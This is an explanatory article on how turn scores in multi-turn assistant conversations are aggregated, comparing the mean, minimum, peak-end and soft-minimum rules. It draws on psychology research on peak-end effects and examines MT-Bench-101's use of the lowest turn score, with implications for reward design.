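# Weakest-link judgement in multi-turn conversations, and what it implies for reward design

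## What does it mean to judge a conversation by its worst response?

A conversation with an AI assistant usually runs over several turns, each made up of a user message and the assistant's reply. Developers score these conversations to compare assistants, and they use similar scores to train new ones. Scoring a whole conversation is harder than scoring a single reply, because the replies can differ a lot in quality. If an assistant gives four good replies and one bad one, how good was the conversation?

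If a conversation contains four good answers and one wrong one, its average score will be quite high. But a user who needed all five answers to fill in a tax form may well call the conversation a failure. Some researchers think this reaction is typical and that people rate a conversation by its worst reply. If so, a developer who averages the scores is measuring, and perhaps training for, something users don't care about much. But if people don't judge conversations this way, counting only the worst reply throws away most of the information in the scores.

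### A claim about people and a rule for scores

"A conversation is only as good as its worst reply" can mean two things. The first is weakest-link judgement, the claim that when people rate a whole conversation, their rating follows the worst turn. We can test this claim against people's ratings. The second is the minimum rule, which scores a conversation by the lowest score that any of its replies received. The minimum rule is a procedure, so it can't be shown to be false, though it can suit a purpose well or badly.

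Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to score every reply from 1 to 10 in *MT-Bench-101*, a benchmark of multi-turn dialogue, and took the lowest score as the score of the dialogue. They justified this partly by human intuition, since one failed response can compromise a dialogue whose turns depend on each other. They also had a technical reason that doesn't depend on how people judge conversations. Each model received a prepared history of good replies and answered only the newest message, so it could pick up the pattern of the earlier replies and earn higher scores in later turns. Taking the lowest score keeps those higher scores from raising the dialogue's score.

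*Soda-Eval* (2024), a work on evaluating open-domain chat, justifies using the minimum on the grounds that a dialogue with a critical error cannot reasonably count as good. This is a view about what "good" ought to mean, though it sounds like a claim about psychology. Most of the dialogues then scored 2, which leaves little to tell them apart.

Scoring a conversation by its worst response can be useful even if people don't judge conversations that way. A bank, for example, may want to know the worst thing its assistant said to a customer, however the customer rated the chat. It's also possible that people do judge by the worst response, but that the minimum score makes a poor training signal because it doesn't show how good the other replies were.

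Research on mathematical reasoning also uses the weakest-link metaphor, but in a stricter sense. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the logical principle that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is correct. In a conversation, one bad response doesn't necessarily undo the good ones. For example, if the assistant gives the correct departure time for a train in the second turn and a bad restaurant tip in the third, the user can still catch the train.

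### Who gives the ratings

A turn score is a rating of a single reply. A dialogue rating is a rating of a whole conversation, given directly by the rater instead of calculated from turn scores. Psychologists have long collected the same pair of measurements for other experiences. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, asked 32 people to rate their feelings continuously during short film clips and then rate each clip overall. Testing weakest-link judgement requires both kinds of rating for the same conversations. It also requires conversations whose replies vary in quality, because when all the replies are about equally good, the lowest turn score is close to the average.

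It matters whether a rating comes from the person who held the conversation (first-person) or from someone who reads the transcript afterwards (third-party). In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) collected both kinds of rating for a spoken assistant. They found that the average of the turn labels tracked the third-party dialogue ratings reasonably well, but not the first-person ones. They pointed out that annotators could re-read the dialogue, while users of a spoken system can forget what happened in it. The turn labels also came from annotators, which probably helped them match the third-party ratings.

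Third-party ratings are cheap but noisy. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 124 crowd workers read 200 dialogues about films and rate them from the point of view of the person seeking a recommendation. Differences between the dialogues accounted for only about 30% of the variation in single ratings of satisfaction. Averaging about five raters per dialogue would raise that figure to 69%. The dialogues were between two humans, so the numbers may not apply exactly to AI assistants, but they are a reason to distrust any dialogue rating from a single reader.

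LLM judges, language models that score other models' replies, do much of the scoring in current research. Müller and colleagues recommend treating such a judge as one more rater. A judge can score each turn or rate the whole dialogue directly. *RankJudge* (2026) generates test conversations for LLM judges. One of its prompts tells the judge to score the assistant's overall quality from 1 to 10 and to identify the worst round by number, even if it finds no flaw. Having to look for the worst round may pull the overall score towards that round's quality.

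Averaging turn scores treats every one-point increase alike, even when the increases mean different things. The judge in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a five-point scale and first decides whether a reply meets the particular user's minimum for satisfaction, which lies between 3 and 4. An increase from 3 to 4 therefore means that a dissatisfied user becomes satisfied, while an increase from 4 to 5 means that a satisfied user becomes happier.

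A reward model is a scorer that developers build for training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a model $r$ that assigns a number to each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, in such a way that the probability of people preferring reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ is

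$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Finally they adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Many versions of the procedure treat every prompt as a separate problem. For a conversation of several turns, someone still has to decide which combination of the turn scores the assistant should maximise.

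### The formulas

An aggregation rule is a formula that makes that decision. For a conversation with $T$ turns and turn scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the main candidates are:

- Mean rule: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$
- Minimum rule: $\min(s_1, \dots, s_T)$
- Last-turn rule: $s_T$
- Position-weighted rule: $\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t s_t$, where the weights $w_t$ depend only on a turn's place in the conversation and add up to 1
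- Peak-end rule: $\lambda s_{\text{peak}} + (1-\lambda) s_T$, often with $\lambda = \frac{1}{2}$
- Soft minimum: $\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t s_t$ with $v_t = \dfrac{e^{-s_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{-s_j/\tau}}$

All of them give a number between the lowest and the highest turn score. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* similarly starts from the expectation that people's overall assessment of an experience falls between their ratings of its worst and best parts, but many different assessments would fit within that range.

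The position-weighted rule can give more weight to either early or late turns. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn dialogue, reports a weighted score beside the unweighted one, on the grounds that early turns shape perceived quality most. Ghazarian and colleagues, however, found that later turns had more effect on dialogue ratings. The last-turn rule is the extreme case, in which the final turn has all the weight.

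The peak-end rule is a finding from psychology about how people remember experiences such as films and medical procedures. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) expresses it as a weighted average of the most intense rating and the final one.

The soft minimum gives low scores more weight, wherever they occur. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much more. As $\tau$ approaches 0, all the weight shifts to the worst turn and the result approaches the minimum. As $\tau$ grows, the weights even out and the result approaches the mean. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies these weights to the steps of mathematical solutions. Jia and colleagues use nearly the same formula with the sign reversed. Their model outputs the probability that an error has occurred, so higher numbers are worse and the formula approaches the maximum.

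### Two conversations

Suppose each response in two five-turn conversations is scored from 0 to 10. Conversation A is excellent apart from one bad reply, with scores of 9, 8, 2, 8 and 9. Conversation B is mediocre throughout, with a 6 on every turn.

| Rule | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.2 | 6 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 6 | B |
| Last turn | 9 | 6 | A |
| Position-weighted, weights in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1 | 7.2 | 6 | A |
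| Peak-end, peak = worst turn | 5.5 | 6 | B |
| Peak-end, peak = turn furthest from 5 | 9 | 6 | A |
| Soft minimum, $\tau = 1$ | 2.04 | 6 | B |
| Soft minimum, $\tau = 10$ | 6.38 | 6 | A |

The two peak-end rows differ only in what counts as the peak. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* describes it as the moment of greatest pleasure or pain, which in a conversation could be the best reply or the worst. If the peak is the worst turn, A gets (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5 and loses. If it is the turn furthest from a neutral midpoint of 5, the peak is a 9, which is four points from the midpoint, while the 2 is three points away. A then gets (9 + 9)/2 = 9. But the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, so the 9 and the 2 are equally far from it, and this version of the rule does not determine which is the peak.

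The ambiguity is just as large with real data. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed people a virtual-reality film with pleasant and unpleasant scenes and computed both versions of the rule. For the regular cut of the film, averaging the ending with the highest rating gave 5.425, while averaging it with the lowest gave 2.925. Anyone who reports that a conversation "follows the peak-end rule" therefore needs to say which peak they mean, because the rule is close to weakest-link judgement when the peak is the worst turn and nearly the opposite when it is the best.

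Under the soft minimum, B wins when $\tau$ is below about 7.2, and A wins when it is above that. The right temperature depends on the scale of the scores, so a reported temperature means little without their range. If we divide all the scores by ten, so that they run from 0 to 1, A now wins at $\tau = 1$, with 0.638 against B's 0.6. At that temperature, the rule is almost a pure minimum on the ten-point scale but close to a mean on the unit scale.

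The position-weighted row doesn't show how position affects the score, because A's scores are the same forwards and backwards. Moving the bad reply to the start (2, 9, 8, 8, 9) lowers A's position-weighted score to 6.33, while moving it to the end (9, 8, 8, 9, 2) raises it to 8.07. With the bad reply at the end, the last-turn rule gives A only 2. The mean and the minimum don't change with the order.

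### What changes with the rule

Suppose one assistant tends to produce conversations like A and another tends to produce ones like B. A developer who ranks them by the mean will ship the first. If users judge by the weakest link, they will prefer the second.

Training makes the difference larger, because each rule trades off turns differently. Under the mean, one extra point on each of four replies offsets a four-point loss on the fifth, so an assistant can get a high reward while still giving an occasional terrible reply. Under the minimum, improving the four good replies in A doesn't raise the reward until the bad one improves. In B, where all five replies tie for worst, improving any one of them alone doesn't raise the reward either.

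Longer conversations also score worse when judged by their worst response, even if the assistant is equally reliable on every turn. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of being bad, a five-turn conversation has about a 23% chance of containing at least one bad reply, and a twenty-turn conversation has about a 64% chance. The expected mean score is the same for both.

Judging a conversation by its lowest-scoring reply requires scores that are comparable from one turn to the next, and training a reward model on pairwise comparisons does not guarantee that. As Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons between replies provide information only about differences in reward. Since people compare replies to the same prompt, adding a constant to the rewards of every reply to that prompt would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged. For example, two assistants might be given the same prepared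 history and scored on two turns, with the first getting 4 and 7 and the second getting 5 and 5. The second has the higher minimum. Adding 3 to both assistants' scores on the opening turn, a shift that the comparisons cannot rule out, gives the first 7 and 7 and the second 8 and 5. The first assistant now has the higher minimum, although its mean is half a point higher than the second's both before and after the shift.

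Using the minimum instead of the mean can substantially lower a model's reported score. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that runs several multi-turn benchmarks under one set of scoring rules, includes an instruction-following test in which one turn can carry several instructions, so scores are combined both within a turn and across turns. With the mean at both levels, Qwen3-Max scored 81.73% and GLM-5 scored 52.63%. With the mean within turns and the minimum across them, they scored 68.61% and 25.88%. With the minimum at both levels, they scored 47.50% and 7.13%.

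The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same under these changes. GPT-5.4 led Gemma-4-31B by half a point when taking the minimum across turns only, and trailed it by less than half a point when taking the minimum at both levels, but gaps that small are within the statistical uncertainty. The gaps between models changed much more than the ranking. Qwen3-Max led GLM-5 by 29 points under the mean and by 43 when taking the minimum across turns.

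## Why might people give the worst moment the most weight?

Psychologists' best-known account of how people sum up long experiences is the peak-end rule, under which people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. Psychologists have also found that bad events tend to affect people more than equally good ones, and that people sometimes reject an option outright because it fails a single requirement. Any of these could make one bad reply lower the rating of a whole conversation. They differ in how far the rating would fall and whether the good replies would still count.

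### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman used their film clips to test whether people add up their feelings over time. If they do, a long unpleasant film should seem worse than a short one. The 32 participants each watched pleasant clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and unpleasant ones, such as an amputation, with some shown in full and others cut to about a third of their length. Length made almost no difference of its own. After allowing for the most intense feeling and the final one, the correlation between a clip's length and its overall rating was 0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones. Fredrickson and Kahneman called this duration neglect.

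For the pleasant clips, the sum of the most intense and the final feeling correlated at 0.78 with the overall rating. For the unpleasant clips, the most intense feeling correlated more strongly with the rating on its own (0.76) than when combined with the final feeling (0.69). The result for unpleasant clips fits weakest-link judgement, but it's hard to tell whether people relied on the worst, last or average moment, because Fredrickson and Kahneman had deliberately picked clips that stayed much the same from beginning to end. In the unpleasant clips, the worst and final feelings correlated at 0.91. The average feeling added no new information either, so they left it out of the analysis. The participants also watched two clips that produced varied or mixed feelings, which would be more useful here, but Fredrickson and Kahneman reported results only for the steady ones.

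If duration neglect applies to conversations, adding more good replies won't do much to offset a bad one. Suppose an assistant gives one reply worth 2 and all its other replies are worth 8. The mean rises from 6.8 in a five-turn conversation to 7.7 in a twenty-turn one. The minimum stays at 2, and the peak-end score stays at 5 if the peak is the worst reply and the last reply is an 8.

*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* describes an experiment by Varey and Kahneman in which the participants' task resembled reading a list of turn scores. They saw discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that another person had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged how bad the whole episode was. The worst and last ratings, weighted equally, explained 94% of the variance in their judgements. Adding the episode's length explained only another 3%.

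Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less bad than 2-5-8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The worst rating is 8 in both, so people who judged only by the worst moment would have found them equally bad. The peak-end rule predicts the result, since the average of the worst and final ratings falls from 8 to 6. The mean of all the ratings also falls, but only from 5 to 4.75.

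Kahneman and his co-authors then tried the same thing with real pain. Thirty-two men held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. They also held the other hand in equally cold water for 90 seconds, and over the last 30 the water warmed by about a degree but was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. In a replication without continuous discomfort ratings, 24 of 37 did. The choice depended on whether the ending felt better. Of the 21 men whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the 11 who felt little or no relief, only five did.

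For most of the men, the worst moments of the two trials were about equally bad, so the worst moment can't explain the preference. The experiment therefore offers little support for weakest-link judgement. It mainly demonstrates the effect of the end, although it is famous as a demonstration of the peak-end rule.

The same is true of *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), a much larger medical trial in which 682 patients reported their pain every minute during the procedure. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the procedure slightly longer but its final minutes less painful (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10). Pain at the worst moment was almost identical in the two groups, at 8.0 and 8.1. Patients with the gentler ending nevertheless remembered less discomfort overall,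 rating it 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the other group.

Average pain predicted remembered discomfort better (correlation 0.56) than the worst moment (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33) did. Part of this advantage may be statistical, since an average of many ratings contains less random error than one rating. The mean would have the same advantage over the minimum in any study of conversations, so predicting people's judgements slightly better wouldn't show that people average.

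Observers seem to follow a similar pattern. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* summarises an earlier colonoscopy study in which the doctor and nurse also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's ratings. Their judgements depended mostly on the worst and final moments and were unrelated to how long the procedure took. This gives some reason to expect peak-end effects in third-party ratings of conversations as well as in users' own.

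Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 results on the peak-end rule. The peak and the end together correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). This was stronger than the effect of the first moment or of any upward or downward trend, and length had essentially no effect. But the plain average did about as well as the peak and end.

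The meta-analysis also found a weaker effect for the "trough", the *least intense* moment of an experience. During a painful procedure, that is when the patient is most comfortable, so we can learn little from this result about how much the worst moment matters.

### Experiences with good and bad parts

In a wholly unpleasant experience such as a colonoscopy, the peak is always the worst moment, so the peak-end rule differs from weakest-link judgement only in also giving weight to the ending. Conversations with assistants usually have both good and bad moments, so the peak may be an excellent reply. In that case, the two accounts make nearly opposite predictions.

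It's also hard to say which conversations count as mixed, because a scale of reply quality has no natural zero, unlike a pain scale, where zero means nothing hurts. If a user rates three replies 6, 4 and 6 out of 10, we can't tell from the numbers whether the 4 was unpleasant or just less helpful than the others.

Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating multiepisode events*, studied how people evaluate an ordinary day, which is nearly always a mixed experience. About 800 people in each of the United States, France and Denmark reported how they had felt during each episode of the previous day, and whether the day had included a wonderful moment or an awful one. The average feeling, weighted by the length of each episode, best predicted how people evaluated the day. The end of the day made no difference. Having had an awful moment affected the evaluation, while having had a wonderful one did so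 only occasionally.

This is probably a better guide to conversations than the pain experiments, and it suggests that people mostly average but give an awful moment some extra weight. For Conversation A, which scored 9, 8, 2, 8 and 9, the dialogue rating would fall somewhat below the mean of 7.2 but stay well above 2.

Awful and wonderful moments contributed more to comparative evaluations than to absolute ones. If conversations work the same way, a bad reply will count for more when people choose between two conversations than when they score one alone. Developers who train on comparisons would then see a stronger weakest-link effect than developers who collect ratings. A day also has no single purpose, and Miron-Shatz left open whether the results extend to events with a more unified content and goal. That uncertainty applies to a conversation about filling in a tax form, but perhaps less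 to an evening of idle chat with an assistant, which may not have a single purpose either.

There is less reason to expect a single excellent reply to raise people's judgement of a whole conversation. Mah and Bernstein (2019) tested the peak-end rule on small, simple positive experiences and found little evidence of it in children or adults. In a review of the research, *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences*, Fredrickson (2000) called the evidence for the rule "robust, but qualified".

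Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an older experiment by Fredrickson that used actual conversations. Participants talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Some believed the relationship would end that day, and others expected to continue it on another day. Participants watched recordings of parts of their conversations and rated how they had felt at the time. Their feelings during the final session corresponded strongly to their impression of the whole relationship if they thought it was over, but not if they expected it to continue.

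The last part of a conversation may matter only if people think of it as an ending. With an AI assistant, it is often unclear whether they do. A user may stop because the problem is solved, give up in annoyance, or leave the window open and come back the next day. A bad final reply should lower the rating most when the user regards the conversation as finished.

### How much worse is bad than good?

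The special role of awful moments in Miron-Shatz's data fits a broader pattern that psychologists call negativity bias. Roy Baumeister and colleagues reviewed a wide range of research in 2001 and concluded that bad is stronger than good. In the same year, Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman distinguished several versions of the idea. One is that a bad event affects people more than an equally large good event. Another, which they called negativity dominance, is that a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts.

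The first version doesn't get us to weakest-link judgement. Take Conversation A again and treat 5 out of 10 as neutral. Its replies are then worth +4, +3, −3, +3 and +4. If people count each bad point $k$ times as heavily as a good one, the average is

$$\frac{4 + 3 - 3k + 3 + 4}{5} = \frac{14 - 3k}{5}.$$

Conversation B, with a 6 on every turn, is worth +1. If bad points count double ($k = 2$), A is still worth more, at 1.6. People would prefer B only if $k$ were greater than 3. So someone can have a substantial negativity bias and still prefer A, the conversation with the terrible reply. Negativity dominance is closer to weakest-link judgement, but it implies only that the mixture seems worse than the sum of its parts, not that the good parts stop counting.

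One explanation for negativity bias is that bad acts are often more informative than good ones. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston developed this idea for judgements of people. Dishonest people tell the truth most of the time, so a true statement is only weak evidence that someone is honest. A single fraud is strong evidence of dishonesty because honest people rarely commit fraud.

A user who can't check every answer might reason similarly about an assistant. Suppose that half of all assistants get 2% of their answers wrong and the other half get 30% wrong. A user checks five answers and finds one error. The probability that the assistant is the unreliable kind is

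$$\frac{5(0.3)(0.7)^4}{5(0.3)(0.7)^4 + 5(0.02)(0.98)^4} \approx 0.80.$$

If all five answers had been correct, the probability would have been only about 0.16. One error can reasonably change the user's opinion this much without any bias.

But good replies still count if people treat a bad one as evidence about the assistant. If the user checks twenty answers and finds one error, the probability that the assistant is unreliable falls to about 2%. A bad reply should therefore do much less damage in a long conversation than in a short one, whereas duration neglect predicts that it will do as much damage in both. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the number of good replies around a fixed bad one.

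The type of failure should matter as well. Skowronski and Carlston argued that for ability, unlike honesty, good performances are often more informative than bad ones. A strong chess player sometimes blunders, but a beginner almost never plays a brilliant game. By this reasoning, a user who catches an assistant inventing a source should mark the whole conversation down heavily, because it casts doubt on the other answers. A user who sees the assistant fail at one hard proof after completing four others might hardly mind, even though both failures could get the same turn score of 2.

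### Requirements that nothing can offset

People don't always let good features make up for bad ones. Someone looking for a flat may refuse to consider one without running water, however low the rent. In 1970 the decision researcher Hillel Einhorn set out models of such choices, including conjunctive judgement, in which an option has to be good enough on every attribute, and disjunctive judgement, in which it only has to be outstanding on one. If people treat the replies in a conversation as a set of requirements, they will judge it conjunctively and find the whole conversation unacceptable because of one unacceptable reply.

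A strict conjunctive judgement is similar to the minimum rule, but it only gives a pass or a fail. If every reply has to score at least 5, Conversation A fails and B passes. A third conversation with scores of 9, 9, 5, 9 and 9 also passes. The minimum rule would rank it below B because its lowest score is lower than B's, but someone who only checks for failures has no reason to.

Einhorn approximated conjunctive judgements by multiplying the scores, each raised to some power, instead of adding them. With equal powers that add up to 1, this is the geometric mean, which falls sharply as any one score approaches zero. Conversation A gets about 6.36 and beats B's 6. If the bad reply scored 1 instead of 2, A would get about 5.53 and lose. Under a multiplicative rule, a conversation can therefore win despite a poor reply but lose because of a dreadful one, which seems closer to how a reasonable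 user might react than the mean or the minimum.

Norman Anderson's averaging model is the main alternative. It treats an overall judgement as a weighted average of the parts, so extra good replies can always offset a bad one to some extent. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* cites this model to explain why a milder ending improves an unpleasant episode.

Averaging and weakest-link judgement can produce similar ratings, because an averaging model can give bad items larger weights, as the soft minimum does. If the soft minimum's temperature is low enough, its ratings are almost indistinguishable from those of a person who judges by the worst reply. Ratings of conversations with one bad turn may therefore fit both models. A better test would keep the bad turn fixed and improve the others. Weakest-link judgement predicts no change in the dialogue rating, while averaging predicts at least a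 small increase.

### Evidence from web search

Web search is closer to a conversation with an assistant than a colonoscopy is. A person with a complicated question enters a query, reads the results and tries another query. Researchers can score each query separately and then ask the person about the whole session. In *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session*, Jiang and Allan (2016) examined 80 sessions by 20 people, with an average of 4.9 queries per session. They scored each query by how well its results put the most relevant documents first, then compared these scores with users' ratings of their own performance and the task's difficulty.

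| Score used for the session | Performance, rank correlation | Performance, linear correlation | Difficulty, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query | 0.358 | 0.348 | −0.379 |
| Last query | 0.354 | 0.371 | −0.419 |
| Mean of all queries | 0.320 | 0.352 | −0.302 |
| First query | 0.227 | 0.259 | −0.156 |
| Best query | 0.204 | 0.269 | −0.177 |

The worst query has the highest rank correlation with performance, as weakest-link judgement predicts, but the top correlations are very close. With 80 sessions, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.53, and that assumes the sessions are independent, although each person contributed four. The last query and the mean both do slightly better than the worst query on the linear measure. The best query seems to matter less than the worst, but even that is uncertain with so few sessions.

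Session length may also have inflated the correlation for the worst query. Users who entered more queries thought they had performed worse, perhaps because they were struggling. The worst of ten queries also tends to be worse than the worst of three, just by chance. So the worst score could track users' ratings partly because it tracks the number of queries. The same problem will arise in conversations if people who get bad answers keep asking.

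*Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports a laboratory study of complex search tasks in which satisfaction with the session correlated mostly with the last query. This could be a memory effect, or it could be because the last query is often the one that finally worked or the one after which the user gave up, so its quality indicates whether the search succeeded.

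The study also found that people's satisfaction with one query depended on the other queries in the session, which makes turn scores harder to interpret. If a terrible second reply puts a user in a bad mood, the user may give lower scores to the third and fourth replies too. Those lower scores reduce the mean, so the mean may predict the dialogue rating well even though one bad reply caused most of the dissatisfaction. Using scores from readers who each see only one turn would avoid this, but those readers couldn't tell whether a reply made sense in context.

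Within a single query, the average or maximum usefulness of the documents people clicked on was a much better sign of satisfaction than the relevance of the top results. The maximum makes sense here because someone who wants to know a museum's opening hours needs only one page that gives them, and loses just a few seconds on the useless ones. This is a disjunctive judgement, the opposite of weakest-link. A user who asks an assistant for ten possible company names will probably be happy if one of them is good, but would be unhappy with ten lines of code if one of them didn't work.

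### How a wrong reply differs from a painful moment

Most of the research on peaks and ends concerns feelings such as pain, which patients can report as it rises and falls. But a reply can feel fine and still be wrong. If an assistant confidently gives someone the wrong deadline for a tax return, the person may leave the conversation satisfied and discover the mistake only when the fine arrives. Their rating at the end of the chat would not reflect the worst turn, although a tax adviser reading the transcript would spot the error.

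One wrong reply can also make the right ones useless, as when a user needs all five answers to fill in a form. That user has good reason to call the conversation a failure, even without negativity bias or selective memory.

*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* raises the related possibility that people discount the pleasure of hoping for a good outcome if the episode ends in disappointment. For example, an assistant may please its user in each of four turns by seeming to close in on a software bug. If the final fix doesn't work, those turns may lose most of their value in retrospect, and the last turn will decide the rating.

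Turn scores also don't measure what a moment means to the person. Fredrickson suggested that researchers assess the personal meanings of particular moments. An annotator might give both a clumsy greeting and a wrong dose of medicine 3 out of 10, but users would not treat them as equally serious. If people seem to ignore some low scores and react strongly to others, the reason may be that the turn scores don't measure how much each reply mattered, and the aggregation rule may be fine.

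Chat users also have the transcript in front of them, while a patient has to rely on memory. The transcript might weaken any peak-end effect for users who scroll back, but forgetting doesn't seem to be the whole cause. On average, the men in the cold-water experiment correctly judged the longer trial to be longer, and most chose it anyway. Kahneman and his co-authors concluded that people had the information but didn't pay attention to it.

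People may take more of an experience into account when they know in advance that they will have to judge it. In a second experiment, Fredrickson and Kahneman had 96 students rank the film clips after seeing all of them. For the unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 among students who knew about the task beforehand and 0.12 among those who didn't. Annotators know from the start that they will rate a conversation, whereas users may see an unexpected survey when they finish, so annotators might take more of the conversation into account.

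Researchers could test whether people judge a conversation by its worst reply because of how they remember the conversation or because of what they needed from it. They would write pairs of conversations with the same turn scores, one in which each answer builds on the previous one and one in which the questions are unrelated. If the bad reply lowers the dialogue rating equally in both, a general tendency to overweight bad moments is the likelier cause. If it lowers the rating only when the answers depend on each other, the minimum rule suits conversations with dependent steps, and there is little psychological reason to apply it to the rest.

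## Do expert ratings of whole dialogues match the lowest turn score?

Bai and colleagues ran the most direct test of this question for language models. They asked experts to rate 100 whole dialogues from MT-Bench-101 and compared the ratings with GPT-4's scores for the individual replies. The lowest turn score agreed with the experts' ratings 87% of the time, and the average agreed 75% of the time. This supports weakest-link judgement, but not strongly, because the measure of agreement and the instructions given to the experts may both have favoured the lowest score.

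### The benchmark

MT-Bench-101 contains 1,388 dialogues with 4,208 turns, or about three per dialogue. Each dialogue tests one of 13 skills, such as remembering an earlier detail, solving a maths problem in stages, or sticking to a correct answer when the user wrongly objects. GPT-4 wrote over 1,000 candidate dialogues for each skill. Five people screened every candidate, and Bai and colleagues kept only those that all five considered high quality. GPT-4 also does the scoring, with separate guidelines for each skill.

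One dialogue tests whether the assistant can follow a change of topic. The user asks for a film with a complex plot and is told about *Inception*, then asks for a breakfast that suits a keto diet, and finally asks, "Does the movie leave the ending open to the audience's interpretation?" One model replied that no film called "Leave" exists. GPT-4 scored that reply 1 out of 10, so under the minimum rule the whole dialogue also scores 1, no matter how good the breakfast advice was.

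In six of the tasks, the first turn only provides context and GPT-4 doesn't score it. That leaves an average of 2.6 scored replies per dialogue. At least 194 of the dialogues (14%) have only one scored reply, including every dialogue about correcting a mistake or sticking to a correct answer. The minimum and the mean are identical in those dialogues, so the difference between 87% and 75% must come from the others.

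### Golden replies

Bai and colleagues call the prepared history the "golden context". Its replies keep the dialogue coherent and give every model the same history, however bad the model's own earlier replies were. To see how copying these replies affects the scores, they tested ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, on two tasks. Its scores rose from turn to turn with the golden history but gradually fell with its own history as errors built up.

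MT-Bench-101 replaces a failed reply with a golden one before the next message arrives, so the failure can't affect later turns. This fits poorly with the argument that one failed response can compromise a connected dialogue. The technical reason for using the minimum, that scores in later turns are inflated, still holds.

Later research confirms that prepared histories change the results. *RMTBench* (2025), a role-playing benchmark, found that they tend to make models look better than they are, especially small models, which use the earlier replies as examples. Prepared histories also help for reasons other than copying. In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), which tests factual questions, models gave more accurate final answers after a clean history than after their own, and the quality of a model's earlier answers correlated at 0.36 with the accuracy of its last one. In the *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) conversations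 where the user keeps revising details such as room assignments or budgets, showing the model only the user's messages preserved nearly all the benefit of a prepared history, so the main problem there was the model's own outdated summaries.

A model's lowest score in MT-Bench-101 doesn't reflect errors that the golden replies prevented, so its lowest score could be lower in a real conversation.

### The experts' ratings

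Five experts rated the overall quality of 100 randomly chosen dialogues on a scale of 1 to 10, and a majority vote decided each dialogue's final rating. Bai and colleagues then compared these ratings with several versions of their automatic scoring.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 80% |
| Minimum rule, with scoring guidelines | 87% |
| Minimum rule, without scoring guidelines | 77% |
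| Mean rule, with scoring guidelines | 75% |

Removing the scoring guidelines reduced agreement almost as much as replacing the minimum with the mean.

With 100 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 92% for the minimum and 66% to 83% for the mean. The overlap doesn't settle which rule is better, because both scored the same dialogues. The uncertainty in the 12-point gap depends on how often the two rules failed together, which Bai and colleagues don't report. If the mean failed on every dialogue where the minimum did, plus 12 more, the interval for the gap is about 6 to 18 points. If their failures were unrelated, it is about 1 to 23 points. The minimum probably did agree with the experts more often, but its true lead could be very small.

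The sample is also too small to break down by task. A random 100 dialogues would include about five on general reasoning and eleven on working out what a pronoun refers to. If people judge a dialogue by its worst reply because they need every answer to be right, the minimum should match expert ratings better when each answer depends on the last. We can't tell whether it does from so few dialogues per task.

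### What counts as agreement

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, devised the measure of agreement that Bai and colleagues used. They had people and language models vote on which of two assistants gave the better answer, and defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges cast the same vote on a randomly chosen question. Matching votes were easy to identify because the only options were A, B and tie. Bai and colleagues applied the measure to scores from 1 to 10, but don't say whether close scores counted as agreement or whether they rounded the means.

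*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives the usual formula for percentage agreement, which counts only exact matches. This would put the mean at a disadvantage, because it can be a fraction that no whole-number rating can match. The mean of 8 and 9 is 8.5, for example, while the lowest of several whole-number scores is always a whole number. If Bai and colleagues didn't round the mean, it couldn't match the experts on any dialogue where it was fractional. There can't have been more than 25 such dialogues, because the mean matched the experts on 75, but a dozen would be enough to produce the whole gap.

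Exact matching also ignores the size of an error. Suppose the turn scores are 9, 9 and 2, and the experts rate the dialogue 6. The mean of 6.67 is close and the minimum of 2 is far off, but both count as failures.

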